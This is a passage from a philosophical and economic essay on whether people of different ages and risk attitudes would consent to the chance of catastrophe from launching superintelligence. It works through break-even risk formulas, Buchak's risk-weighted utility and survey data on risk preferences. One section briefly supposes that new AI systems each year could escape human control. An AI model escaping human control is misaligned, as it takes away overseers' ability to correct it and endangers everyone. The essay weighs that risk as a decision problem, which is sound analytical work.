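The length of the slowdown matters a great deal. Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause but argues for slowing down. Haggstrom (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes its most concrete offer, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. He calculates that even with six more generations of models before the point of no return, the waits would add up to only 84 days, which he considers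 hopelessly inadequate. A delay that short can be defended without setting the old against the young. Carla's chance of dying in 84 days is just under 1%, so she would come out ahead if the risk fell from 20% to about 19%.

Eli Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If he is right, Ana and Carla again want different launch dates. With a 20% risk today, a delay of more than about four and a half years would leave Carla with fewer expected years of life than launching now, even if it removed the risk completely. Ana could wait ten years and lose almost nothing, since 99% of women her age are still alive at 35.

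Amodei's more basic objection to treating AI as a throw of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster is that the probability depends on what developers and governments do. Bostrom's formula allows for this only through $r$. If nobody uses a delay to make AI safer, $r$ is zero, and waiting harms Carla without benefiting Ana. What a person would agree to therefore depends on what others would do with the time, which neither Ana nor Carla controls.

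They also don't control the date. Bostrom worries that the people with influence over deployment may always come from groups that are neither very old nor very sick, and that would do best by waiting for decades. After those decades, a new group may be in charge with its own reasons for delay. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but thinks it is less likely to do so if a single developer or an international body could decide alone. He also notes that some people may want an early launch for glory, profit or influence, so those in charge could instead launch too early for Ana.

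### A risk that comes back every year

So far, all the danger has come on the day of the launch. Everyone alive that day faces the same probability of dying from it, whatever their age, though Ana would lose more years than Carla. AI could also create a risk that recurs each year, for example if every new generation of systems had some chance of escaping human control. People would then differ in how likely they are to die from it as well as in how much they would lose.

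A 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to 4% over Carla's nine years, 14% over Ben's 30 and 24% over Ana's 55. If each of them would otherwise live exactly that long, the risk shortens Ana's life expectancy by nearly seven years and Carla's by about ten weeks. Ana's loss is about 35 times Carla's, whereas with a one-time risk of 4% it would be about six times Carla's. Knowing whether Carla would accept 0.5% a year therefore helps very little in predicting whether Ana would.

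This assumes that AI doesn't lengthen anyone's life. If a launch gave both women the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, Carla would have as many years ahead of her as Ana and would face the yearly risk for as long. The risk would also reduce the gain in life expectancy for both of them. An extra 0.5% chance of death each year cuts a life expectancy of 1,400 years to 175, and seven people in eight would eventually die in the catastrophe. A recurring risk therefore exposes the young more than the old mainly when AI brings wealth, convenience, or medicine that helps only a little.

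Recurring risks can also give the young a reason to hurry. Bostrom points out that the world without superintelligence faces continuing dangers, such as new bioweapons. He expects these dangers to grow and hopes that superintelligence could reduce them. If they gave Ana a 0.5% chance of dying each year, she could expect about 48 more years without AI instead of 55. Her break-even risk for a launch that ended these dangers and left her with 100 years would rise from 45% to 52%. Carla's would stay close to 91%. So anyone who says that yearly risk falls mostly on the young has to say whether the risk comes from having superintelligence or from lacking it.

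### Who is worst off?

When people want different dates, a planner has to decide how much each person's interests should count. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want one.

The argument works only if the people who want an early launch are the ones who are worst off. That is easy to believe of the sick and the poor, but whether it is true of the old depends on how we measure it. Carla is worst off if we count years remaining, since she has 9, but Ana is worst off if we count years lived so far, since she has had 25. If we count total lifespan, Ana and Ben are tied for worst off at 80 years each, and Carla is best off at 89.

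The choice of measure can change the direction of the argument. Under Bostrom's constant death rates, a planner who counts everyone's expected years equally launches after 4.8 years. If Carla's years count double because she has so few left, the date moves forward to 2.8 years. If Ana's count double because she has had so few, it moves back to 6.4. (Doubling is arbitrary, but any extra weight would push the date in the same direction.)

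Bostrom thinks years already lived are the wrong measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. That seems right, but both would otherwise die at the same age. So although the case shows that Ana's youth is not a disadvantage in itself, it doesn't show that Carla, who will probably reach 89, is worse off than someone who will probably die at 80.

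Bostrom finds total lifespan more plausible, and argues that in rich countries it also favours an early launch. Carla has already survived the hazards that kill some people before 80, but Ana will benefit from decades of medical progress. If recent gains in life expectancy continue, he suggests, people around 80 may have the shortest total lifespans of all. In this example, medicine would have to add more than nine years to Ana's life before Carla became the worse off of the two, which could well happen over 55 years. But if it added ten, Ana would reach 90 and Carla 89, which is hardly a reason to give Carla much extra weight. Bostrom admits that in poor countries, high infant mortality makes it unclear whether total lifespan favours an earlier or a later launch. The "full cup" view, which he rejects, would favour the young more strongly, because Carla has already had a full life and Ana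 has not.

The lifespans above assume no launch. If a launch fails tomorrow, Ana dies at 25, much younger than any of the three would otherwise expect to die. A prioritarian planner who gives extra weight to the shortest lives in each possible outcome would count that death very heavily, and might therefore prefer to wait. Bostrom's argument is stronger if the planner judges people by their prospects before the gamble, because the extra weight then goes to the likely victims of delay.

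Even if he is right about all of this, he has an argument for what a planner should do, not evidence that everyone would agree. Carla's hardship may be a good reason to launch earlier than Ana would like, but doing so would override Ana's preference. Ana could accept that Carla is worse off and still refuse to risk her own life sooner.

### Haggstrom's reply

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations, and he also thinks it misrepresents people alive now. Most of its analysis concerns how long and how well people live, but people want other things too. He suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He expects her to find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

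A defender of Bostrom could say that such people are confused, and that a rapid launch would serve their real preferences. Haggstrom calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a version that offers people very long lives but carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom already allows that people's wishes can depart from their narrow interests, so the objection weakens his calculations less than it weakens predictions of consent based on them. Haggstrom's guess about the average person is also not evidence of what people would choose. Someone who laughs at the question may not believe that anyone could live to 1,000, and her reaction tells us little about what she would risk if she did.

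He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, which he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, and he concedes that this may be too much to ask. At minimum, he wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Because this requires actual agreement, it avoids the weaknesses of arguing from what an imagined person would say.

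But Haggstrom asks for consent only to building superintelligence, not to withholding it. He could defend the difference by saying that a failed launch is irreversible, whereas a society can end a delay whenever it likes. That is a good reason for caution for humanity as a whole. Carla could answer that she will probably be dead before a long delay ends, and that nobody has asked for her consent to the delay either.

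## What it means to differ in attitude to risk

Age explains much of the disagreement between Ana and Carla, but people with identical stakes can also disagree. Suppose Ben has a twin brother who is just as healthy, has the same 30 years left, and would also have 100 if a launch succeeded. If every year counts equally, both should accept any risk below 70%. But at a risk of 50%, Ben might accept the gamble while his twin refuses it.

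### Four reasons to refuse the same gamble

The twin may think the risk is really 80%. His break-even risk is then the same as Ben's, and they disagree only about the facts. Bostrom says in a footnote that groups may differ in their beliefs about how risky AI is or how good life would be afterwards.

Or the twin may get less out of the extra years. Once he has lived to 80, he might care much less about reaching 150. (This is different from the time preference discussed earlier, which depends on how far away a year is, not on how many years came before it.)

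He may also agree with Ben about the probabilities and the value of every year, but still give the chance of immediate death more weight than its probability. He would then have a different attitude to risk in the strict sense.

Finally, Ben's twin may dislike not knowing the probability. Suppose the evidence shows only that the risk is between 20% and 80%. Ben treats it as 50% and accepts. His twin refuses because it could be as high as 80%, although he would have accepted a risk that he knew to be 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

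People who appeal to hypothetical consent usually imagine someone who is well informed, so it matters which of these differences information would remove. Better evidence should bring the twins' estimates of the risk closer together. Knowing the exact risk would also remove the dislike of unknown probabilities, but nobody knows it. If being fully informed means knowing everything that anyone knows today, the twin still faces a range of possible risks. Information might change how much he values extra years, for example if he learns that he would be healthy at 150, but he and Ben could still want different things from life.

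Information does the least to change the extra weight people give to bad outcomes. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) thinks that people can hope to converge on probabilities and on what is in fact good, but sees little hope that they will converge on one attitude to risk. Only knowing the result in advance would settle the twins' disagreement. Both would accept a launch they knew would succeed and refuse one they knew would fail, but then there would be no risk to consent to.

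### When extra years are worth less

Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails. Someone who values all years equally should be indifferent to this bet, so even a small bonus should persuade them to take it. Bostrom suspects that people might still refuse if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

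He models this reluctance with a power utility function,

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-g}}{1-g},$$

where $x$ is the amount of life a person gets and $g$ measures how quickly extra life loses value. If $g$ is zero, every year counts equally. Bostrom takes three values from studies in health economics: 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35. He applies the function to years that he has already adjusted for quality and discounted, but it is simpler here to apply it to plain years. The break-even risk then becomes

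$$p^* = 1 - \left(\frac{L}{S}\right)^{1-g}.$$

For Ben, this gives 64%, 59% and 54%, compared with 70% when all years count equally. With the middle value, 100 years are worth about 2.4 times as much to him as 30, instead of 3.3 times. He would take the coin flip only if heads multiplied his remaining years by more than two and a half.

These are moderate changes, and Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically alter his results. But the estimates presumably reflect how people feel about ordinary lifespans, and they may be of little use for judging the value of living from age 800 to 900.

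Bostrom describes this declining value as a form of risk aversion, as economists usually do. *Risk*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, objects that declining value and risk aversion have little to do with each other. A person can get less from each extra pound and still love the thrill of gambling, or value every penny equally and still avoid risks. Likewise, Ben's twin could want his hundredth year as much as his next one and still be unwilling to bet his life on getting it.

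### When the worst outcome counts for more

Buchak's alternative to expected utility, called risk-weighted expected utility, has room for such a person. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst ($x_1$) to best ($x_n$), starts with the utility of the worst, and then adds each improvement in turn:

$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} r(p_k)\,\bigl[u(x_k)-u(x_{k-1})\bigr].$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of getting $x_k$ or something better, and $r$ is the person's risk function, which never decreases and runs from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, uncertain improvements count for less, so the worst outcomes matter more.

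Buchak illustrates this with a choice of career. Someone values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1 and failure in either at 0. She has a 10% chance of success in music and a 99% chance in law. Music has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99. With the risk function $r(p)=p^2$, music is worth only 0.1 and law 0.98. She would then choose music only if she valued success in it almost ten times as much as she does. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, because each person may decide how to trade safety against the chance of a life that goes extremely well.

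In the AI gamble, immediate death is the worst outcome and has a value of zero. Ben therefore accepts when

$$r(1-p)\,S > L.$$

With $r(p)=p^2$, he breaks even at a 45% risk. The launch then has a 55% chance of success, but he gives success a weight of only 30%.

Buchak thinks people can be too cautious. For example, the musician would be too cautious if she chose law despite a 98% chance of success in music. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) quotes Buchak as saying that a person may care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. A person this cautious has $r(0.5)=1/6$ and would take Bostrom's coin flip only if heads multiplied her remaining years by more than six.

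This suggestion fixes the risk function at just one point. The curve $r(p)=p^{2.585}$ passes through that point and gives Ben a break-even risk of 37%. Two straight lines that meet at the same point would give him 42%, so we shouldn't read much into the exact figure.

Some people may be more cautious still. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends Buchak's theory to allow infinite weight on the worst outcome, giving it the same priority as Rawls's maximin rule does. If Ben had this attitude and were certain to live another 30 years without AI, he would refuse the gamble at any risk above zero. In reality, he could die tomorrow with or without a launch, so the worst outcome is the same either way and can't settle the choice.

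Buchak adds that differences in attitude matter most when the worst outcome is far worse than the others and when people take the gamble only once. Suppose a cautious person and a bold person can each take $4 or flip a coin for a chance at $10. The cautious one may take the $4. But if they face this choice hundreds of times, both should choose the coin, because it is almost certain to pay an average of about $5 a flip. A launch that could kill everyone meets both conditions. Replacing it with a series of smaller launches wouldn't make cautious and bold people agree if each of these could also kill everyone, because nobody would survive the first failure for later successes to offset it.

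### The same limit for different reasons

Ben's break-even risk would also be 45% if he followed expected utility and $g$ were 0.5. In a gamble between immediate death and a fixed number of years, $r(p)=p^2$ and $g=0.5$ give the same limit at every age and for every prize. We therefore can't tell from this limit alone whether Ben cares less about later years or gives extra weight to dying now.

We can distinguish these attitudes by looking at other choices. Suppose Ben is sure to live another 30 years, and a doctor offers him a treatment with an 89% chance of leaving that unchanged, a 10% chance of giving him 40 years instead, and a 1% chance of killing him. Now suppose instead that Ben is dying and must choose between two drugs, one with an 11% chance of giving him 30 years and the other with a 10% chance of giving him 40.

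In both cases, he chooses whether to exchange an 11% chance of 30 years for a 10% chance of 40. In the first, he also has an 89% chance of 30 years whatever he does, but under expected utility theory, anything that is the same either way doesn't affect which option is better. So if he prefers the 40-year drug, he should also accept the treatment. With $g=0.5$, he does both. With $r(p)=p^2$, he prefers the 40-year drug but refuses the treatment, because he doesn't want to give up a certain 30 years.

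This is a version of the Allais paradox. Mogensen reports that when the prizes are money, people tend to choose like the second Ben. No assignment of utilities to the prizes alone can explain that pattern.

### Age and caution together

The figures below come from applying these formulas to all three people when success brings 100 years of life. "Risk-neutral" means that a person counts every year equally and weights each outcome by its probability.

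| | Risk-neutral | Later years count for less ($g=0.26$) | Extra weight on death ($r=p^2$) | Buchak's limit ($r=p^{2.585}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 25 | 45% | 36% | 26% | 21% |
| Ben, 50 | 70% | 59% | 45% | 37% |
| Carla, 80 | 91% | 83% | 70% | 61% |

The limits run from 21% to 91%, so everyone in the table would accept a risk below 21% and refuse one above 91%. For a risk between those figures, at least one person would accept and at least one would refuse. If Ana also cared less about later years, with $g=0.26$, her limit at the cautious end would fall to about 16%.

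Differences in attitude to risk can reverse what age would suggest about who accepts more risk. At Buchak's limit, Ben accepts less risk than a risk-neutral Ana, even though he has 25 fewer years to lose. But Carla's stakes are so different from Ana's that Carla accepts more risk even when she is at her most cautious and Ana is at her boldest.

Attitude to risk matters even for the largest prizes. With 1,400 years to gain, the three risk-neutral limits were almost the same, but at Buchak's limit they fall to 71% for Ana, 77% for Ben and 86% for Carla.

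### Life without AI is a gamble too

These figures treat Ben's 30 years as certain, but a cautious person should give extra weight to the bad outcomes of ordinary life as well.

Suppose Ben has an even chance of living 10 or 50 more years without AI. The average is still 30, and a risk-neutral Ben still breaks even at 70%. But with $r(p)=p^2$, life without AI is worth the same to him as 20 years for sure. If success would give him exactly 100 years, his break-even risk rises from 45% to 55%. At Buchak's limit, it rises from 37% to 50%. Caution still makes him less willing to launch, but by less than the table suggests.

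But the length of life after a launch would be uncertain too. If it varied in the same proportions as the length of ordinary life, a cautious Ben would discount both equally and his limit would return to 45%. If success gave him an even chance of 10 or 190 years, his limit would be 40%. So the uncertainty of ordinary life increases a cautious person's willingness to launch only if success would make the length of life more predictable.

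In all these examples, immediate death is the worst outcome. Some people fear a long and painful illness more, and if ordinary life might end that way, giving extra weight to the worst outcome could make them more willing to launch. Mogensen describes an extreme argument of this kind by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Humanity's survival is a gamble that could go terribly wrong, and in Pettigrew's simplified model, a sufficiently cautious decision-maker who wants to maximise total welfare should support voluntary extinction. Pettigrew takes this conclusion as a reason to distrust the kind of reasoning that leads to it.

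### One planner with one attitude

Jones leaves out most of these differences. In the working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, a single planner decides for a population of identical people by adding up their expected utilities. In the simplest model, the planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. The value of a year of life starts at about 6 years of consumption, and the planner should stop when it reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

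How soon the planner stops the AI depends heavily on $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. When $\gamma$ is 3, the total risk is 2%. But if the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would never start the AI in any of these cases, because the ratio would be 5, already less than 6.

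Jones's $\gamma$ isn't comparable with Bostrom's $g$, because $\gamma$ describes the value of consumption and $g$ describes the value of years lived. In Bostrom's formula, a $g$ of 1 or more would make immediate death infinitely bad. Jones avoids this by setting the value of death at zero and adding a constant to the value of being alive.

Longer lives also raise the risk that the planner will accept, as they did in Jones's one-time gamble. With $\gamma=2$ and unlimited consumption, halving death rates raises the acceptable risk from 7% to 30%. If the planner gives more weight to the distant future, the first figure falls to 3% and the second rises to 91%. Extinction is then a greater loss, but the years that every later generation would gain from lower death rates are also worth more.

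We can infer little from that 91% about what any living person would accept, because it depends on benefits to generations who don't exist yet. Ana would take the same risk only if she cared about those people as much as the planner does. Jones notes that very risk-averse people would be much less willing to gamble, but his planner has only one value of $\gamma$ at a time.

The planner also gives bad outcomes no extra weight. Adding Buchak's $r(p)=p^2$ would roughly halve the smaller limits. For example, with $\gamma=2$ and 10% growth, Jones's limit would fall from 4.9% to about 2.5% without longer lives, and from 29% to about 16% with them.

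### Is extra caution a mistake?

Many decision theorists would call the twin who gives death extra weight irrational. Expected utility theory is still the prevailing theory, and if it is the only rational one, a defender of hypothetical consent can ignore the twin's caution when deciding what a reasonable person would agree to.

One argument for this view is that people who break the theory's rules can end up worse off by their own standards. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and end up with what she started with. She can avoid this if she foresees it and stops early, but *Risk* describes another series of offers that leaves even a careful planner with an avoidable loss. Similar arguments apply to almost all preferences that break the standard rules. Buchak's theory doesn't allow circular preferences, but it does break the rule that people should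 ignore what their options have in common. These arguments therefore give the twin a reason to reconsider his attitude, though perhaps not a decisive one, since he won't be offered a series of trades between launches.

Another argument for maximising expected utility, that it is likely to bring the most utility in the long run, is much weaker here. *Risk* gives the example of an investor who repeatedly puts all her money into start-ups that have a 20% chance of paying back tenfold. Each investment doubles her money on average, but after ten rounds she is almost certainly bankrupt. A failed launch would likewise leave no one to benefit from later gambles.

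A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three replies to the Allais paradox. We can reject expected utility theory (as Buchak does), call the usual preferences irrational, or describe the choices differently so that the preferences fit the theory.

A common way to redescribe the choices is to count regret as part of a bad outcome, since Ben would regret giving up a certain prize and getting nothing. That doesn't work for the AI gamble, because if he loses he will be dead and won't regret anything. *Risk* suggests a description that does work, in which the outcome includes the fact that he chose a risky option when a safe one was available. If Ben cares about that, expected utility theory can allow for his caution. But he and his twin still disagree about the launch, and the new description only changes the explanation of their disagreement.

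Much of the disagreement would remain even if it were irrational to give bad outcomes extra weight, because expected utility theory doesn't specify how quickly extra years should lose value. With Bostrom's highest estimate, $g=0.35$, Ana's limit is 32%, while a risk-neutral Carla's is still 91%. If $g$ could be as high as 0.61, the limits would again run from 21% to 91%, even if everyone followed the theory.

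A decision theorist's view that the twin's caution is a mistake also isn't enough reason to ignore it. If the twin agrees that it is a mistake, he resembles Enoch's patient who is afraid of needles. But if he has heard the arguments and still wants to live cautiously, he is closer to the Christian Scientist, and an agreement that leaves out his caution isn't his.

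## How much people differ in fact, and whether their views follow their stakes

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports on the Global Preference Survey, in which interviewers asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about their willingness to take risks, their patience and their generosity. Each country's sample is nationally representative and usually includes about 1,000 people. Together, the countries contain about 90% of the world's population.

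Each person's risk score combines two measures in roughly equal parts. One is a self-rating of how willing they are to take risks in general. The other comes from five choices between a sure payment and a draw with an equal chance of a larger prize or nothing. The next sure payment was higher if the person chose the draw and lower if they chose the payment, which narrowed down the sure amount they valued as much as the draw.

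Someone who values every pound equally and weights outcomes by their probability would settle at half the prize. Suppose Ben's twin settles at a quarter. He may have the risk function $r(p)=p^2$, which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%, or extra money may quickly lose value for him, with $g=0.5$. We can't tell which from the draw, for the same reason that we couldn't from his break-even risk.

### Mostly within countries

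Differences between countries account for 9% of the variation in risk scores, and the other 91% is between people in the same country. Some of this is noise, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Falk and colleagues note that correcting for noise would raise the share between countries. If the risk questions are about as reliable as such questions usually are, that share would rise to roughly 15% to 18%, so most of the variation would still be within countries.

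The ten countries with the highest average risk tolerance are all in Africa or the Middle East, and Western Europeans are a little more cautious than the world average. But most of the disagreement is between people in the same country, so using one representative person for each country would not resolve it.

Age and sex explain some of what remains. Women score 0.17 standard deviations lower than men of the same age, country and self-rated ability at maths. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) Older people also score lower. The published coefficients imply that an 80-year-old like Carla would typically score about 0.74 standard deviations below a 25-year-old like Ana, and that Ben would score about 0.25 below Ana.

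These are differences between averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen 25-year-old is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen 80-year-old about 70% of the time, and a randomly chosen man is more willing than a randomly chosen woman about 55% of the time. Country, sex, age and maths together account for only 17% of the variation, so knowing all four about someone is a poor substitute for asking her. The analysis doesn't include health, so we can't tell from it whether sick people are bolder or more cautious than healthy people of the same age.

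Patience also varies with age. By the same calculation, Carla would score about 0.44 standard deviations below Ana on a measure of patience based mainly on choices between money now and more money in a year. Impatience would make a very long life less attractive to her. Her break-even risk for an endless life was 76% when she discounted later years at 3%, and would fall to 58% at 6%.

### Growing older, or born earlier?

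The Global Preference Survey interviewed people once, in 2012, so it can't show whether people become more cautious as they age or whether those born in the 1930s were always more cautious than those born in the 1980s. To find out, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly. The German Socio-Economic Panel has done this since 1984 and interviews some 30,000 people a year, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*.

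Even repeated interviews don't fully solve the problem. If people are more cautious in 2010 than in 2005, the reason could be that they are five years older or that there has been a financial crisis. *Risk attitudes across the life course* (2017) deals with this by controlling for specific things that might change attitudes between periods, instead of for the calendar year. Using large representative panels from Germany and the Netherlands, it finds that willingness to take risks falls steadily until about 65 and more slowly after that.

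This suggests that ageing itself makes people more cautious. It also casts some doubt on the 0.74 figure, because the curve it is based on gets steeper with age rather than flatter. If the decline stopped completely at 65, the gap between Ana and Carla would be about 0.47.

The reason for Carla's caution makes no difference for a launch tomorrow, but it matters more for a long delay. With real death rates and steady safety progress, Ana preferred to wait about 28 years, until she was 53. By then she would have fewer years to lose, which is a reason to accept more risk, but she would probably also like risk less. What she agrees to at 25 may therefore differ from what she would agree to when the launch comes.

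### The same person can be bold and cautious

All of this treats willingness to take risks as a single trait. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked American undergraduates how likely they were to take risks in several areas of life, for example by betting, cheating in an exam, bungee jumping or driving after drinking. Few were consistently bold or cautious across these areas.

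A smaller survey found stronger links between people's willingness to take different kinds of risk. Bonem, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2015), in *Age Differences in Risk*, asked 176 people aged 18 to 83 about 40 risky behaviours. People who were more willing to risk their health also tended to be more willing to take ethical risks (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match). But willingness to take social risks, such as disagreeing with a friend, correlated only weakly with willingness to take any other kind (0.16 to 0.34).

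The effect of age also depended on the kind of risk. Compared with young adults, people over 60 saw more danger in health and safety risks and were less willing to take them, but they were more relaxed about social risks. This first survey included only 37 people over 60, recruited by telephone, while most of the young adults were psychology students, so the groups differed in more than age. Bonem and colleagues also report that some earlier experiments found older people more cautious, some found no difference, and a few found them bolder.

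Different methods can also give different answers about the same person. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested the Global Preference Survey's questions on almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many answers predicted how people behaved when real money was at stake, though not always strongly. They conclude that self-ratings and behaviour capture different aspects of a preference, and doubt that one can easily substitute for the other.

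It still seems well established that people differ widely, though how cautious a particular person is, and about what, is much less certain. Meissner, Gassmann and colleagues (2022), in *Individual characteristics associated with risk and time preferences*, used real payments in representative samples from eight European countries and also found that preferences varied with age, sex and income. Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, compared several international datasets and found broadly similar patterns, along with some systematic differences between methods.

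### From a lottery to a launch

We shouldn't infer Ana's or Carla's answer to the AI gamble from these scores. The worst result in the survey's draw is winning nothing, which leaves a person with everything she already had, whereas a failed launch kills her and everyone else.

There is also evidence that people treat gains and losses differently. Weber and colleagues describe a common pattern in which people prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss. Carla could see launching as a bet with the nine years she has, or as her one chance to avoid a death that is otherwise certain. Comparing launching to Russian roulette encourages the first view and comparing it to heart surgery encourages the second, though the odds and the years are the same.

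A more hopeful finding for defenders of hypothetical consent is that much of what looks like a difference in attitude may be a difference in perception. Weber and colleagues separate the two with a simple model,

$$\text{preference} = a \times \text{expected benefit} + b \times \text{perceived risk} + c,$$

where $b$ is a person's attitude to risk as she sees it, and is negative if she dislikes it. When they applied this to the students' answers, differences between men and women, and between areas of life, seemed to come from how people saw the risks and benefits and not from $b$. If the same were true of AI, better information might bring people closer together than the previous section suggested.

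I would not rely on this too heavily when one's own life is at stake, because perceived risk in this model is a feeling about how risky something is, which can differ even when people agree on the odds. In the Global Preference Survey, everyone knew that the chance of winning was 50%, and they still made very different choices.

### Do the old and the sick want it more?

People's views should usually follow their stakes, according to the calculations in earlier sections. Carla's break-even risk with the 100-year prize was 91% and Ana's was 45%. But if Carla is also more cautious than Ana, her caution lowers the risk she would accept, which counters the effect of her stakes.

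How much that matters depends on the prize. With the 100-year prize, even extreme caution didn't bring Carla's limit below Ana's. But suppose success doubles each person's remaining years. Both women would then accept a 50% risk if they were risk-neutral, and if only Carla has the risk function $r(p)=p^2$, her limit falls to 29%. The 80-year-old is then the one holding back. (No survey score translates directly into a risk function, so this shows only what could happen.)

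Even Carla's caution is uncertain. Bonem and colleagues cite a 1976 review of studies in which people chose between a risky option and a safer one. Older people were more cautious when they could skip a question, but not when they had to answer. They may dislike facing a risky choice more than they dislike the risk itself. Nobody can skip the choice about AI, because doing nothing means living with ordinary death rates, but a survey can easily make "don't launch" look like declining to choose.

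The hospital patients aged 80 and over, who were so reluctant to trade time for better health, are more like Carla than any student is. But their choice involved no gamble, because they would have lost the time for certain. Someone who values being alive that much has more to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so the study doesn't show that these patients would refuse a launch.

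A poll that asks only how worried people are about AI can't show why they are worried. Suppose people over 65 are more worried than people under 30. They may think disaster is more likely, or doubt that AI will cure anything in time for them. They may believe both and also dislike risk more, or they may be worried about their grandchildren. Each explanation has different consequences for hypothetical consent. To test whether views follow stakes, a poll would have to state the possible benefit and the chance of catastrophe, ask whether people would accept the risk, and then repeat the question with different numbers.

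### Why people might not answer for themselves

Bostrom expects people's stated views to depart from narrow self-interest, partly because they may misunderstand what is good for them or adjust their answers to sound respectable. Carla may not want to tell an interviewer that she would risk her neighbours' children for a chance at another century, and Ana may not want to say that she would let her grandmother die waiting.

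People may also hold beliefs that the calculations leave out. Bostrom sets aside theology, for example, but someone who expects an afterlife may not assign death a value of zero. Unless we could settle whether there is an afterlife, it would be hard to call this a mistake that an informed person would correct.

People's stakes also depend on whom they care about. Care for older and younger relatives may roughly cancel out, as Bostrom suspects. Friendship doesn't obviously change this, since he points out that the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young haven't made many yet.

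Ben shows how this could work for someone in the middle. Suppose he has a daughter with 60 years left and a mother with 9, values a year of either's life half as much as a year of his own, and expects all three to have 100 years left if a launch succeeds. His break-even risk is 68%, almost the same as the 70% he would accept if he cared only about himself. But it would be 60% if his mother had died, and 77% if he had a mother and no daughter.

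So even if care cancels out across a population, it doesn't cancel out for each person. Carla's limit was 76% with one granddaughter like Ana, but it would be 60% with four. The claim about the population also assumes that people care as much for their elders as for their descendants. If Ana valued a year of Carla's life only a quarter as much as a year of her own, Ana's limit would be 54% instead of 60%, while Carla's would stay at 76%.

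The evidence on whether the old and the young care equally about others is limited and indirect. Falk and colleagues found no significant relationship between age and altruism worldwide, and only a slight rise with age in richer countries. However, they measured willingness to give to good causes, which may have little to do with what people would risk for a grandchild.

### Wanting humanity to continue

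Critics of Bostrom's paper object that even a perfect count of everyone's life-years, including their relatives', would leave out something that existing people want. In one of their examples, everybody becomes infertile but lives a long and happy life. Almost anyone would call this a catastrophe, even though no living person loses a year of life.

A defender of the life-year count can reply that people don't act as if this wish were very strong. Birth rates are falling, and governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change. The defender can also cite Schubert and colleagues, who found that participants did not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way. The critics answer that governments do plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Both sides have a point, because people can care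 somewhat about the future and still spend very little on it.

It helps to ask how strong the wish would have to be to change someone's answer. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as $F$ extra years of her own life. If she thinks humanity will survive without superintelligence, her break-even risk becomes

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{L+F}{S+F}.$$

With the 100-year prize, counting every year equally, the limits are as follows.

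| | No concern for humanity's survival | Worth 10 years of her own life | Worth 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 25 | 45% | 41% | 23% |
| Ben, 50 | 70% | 64% | 35% |
| Carla, 80 | 91% | 83% | 46% |

A mild wish changes little, but one that matters to people as much as the prize halves the highest risk they would accept. If Carla has a wish that strong and Ana has none, they accept about the same risk. So an old woman who opposes a launch that would be in her own interest needn't be confused, or even unusually cautious.

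The wish can also be a reason to launch. If Carla thinks humanity has only a 70% chance of surviving without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would make it safe, her limit in the last column rises from 46% to 61%. Two people who care equally about humanity's future can therefore disagree about launching because they disagree about what threatens it.

### The people who build AI

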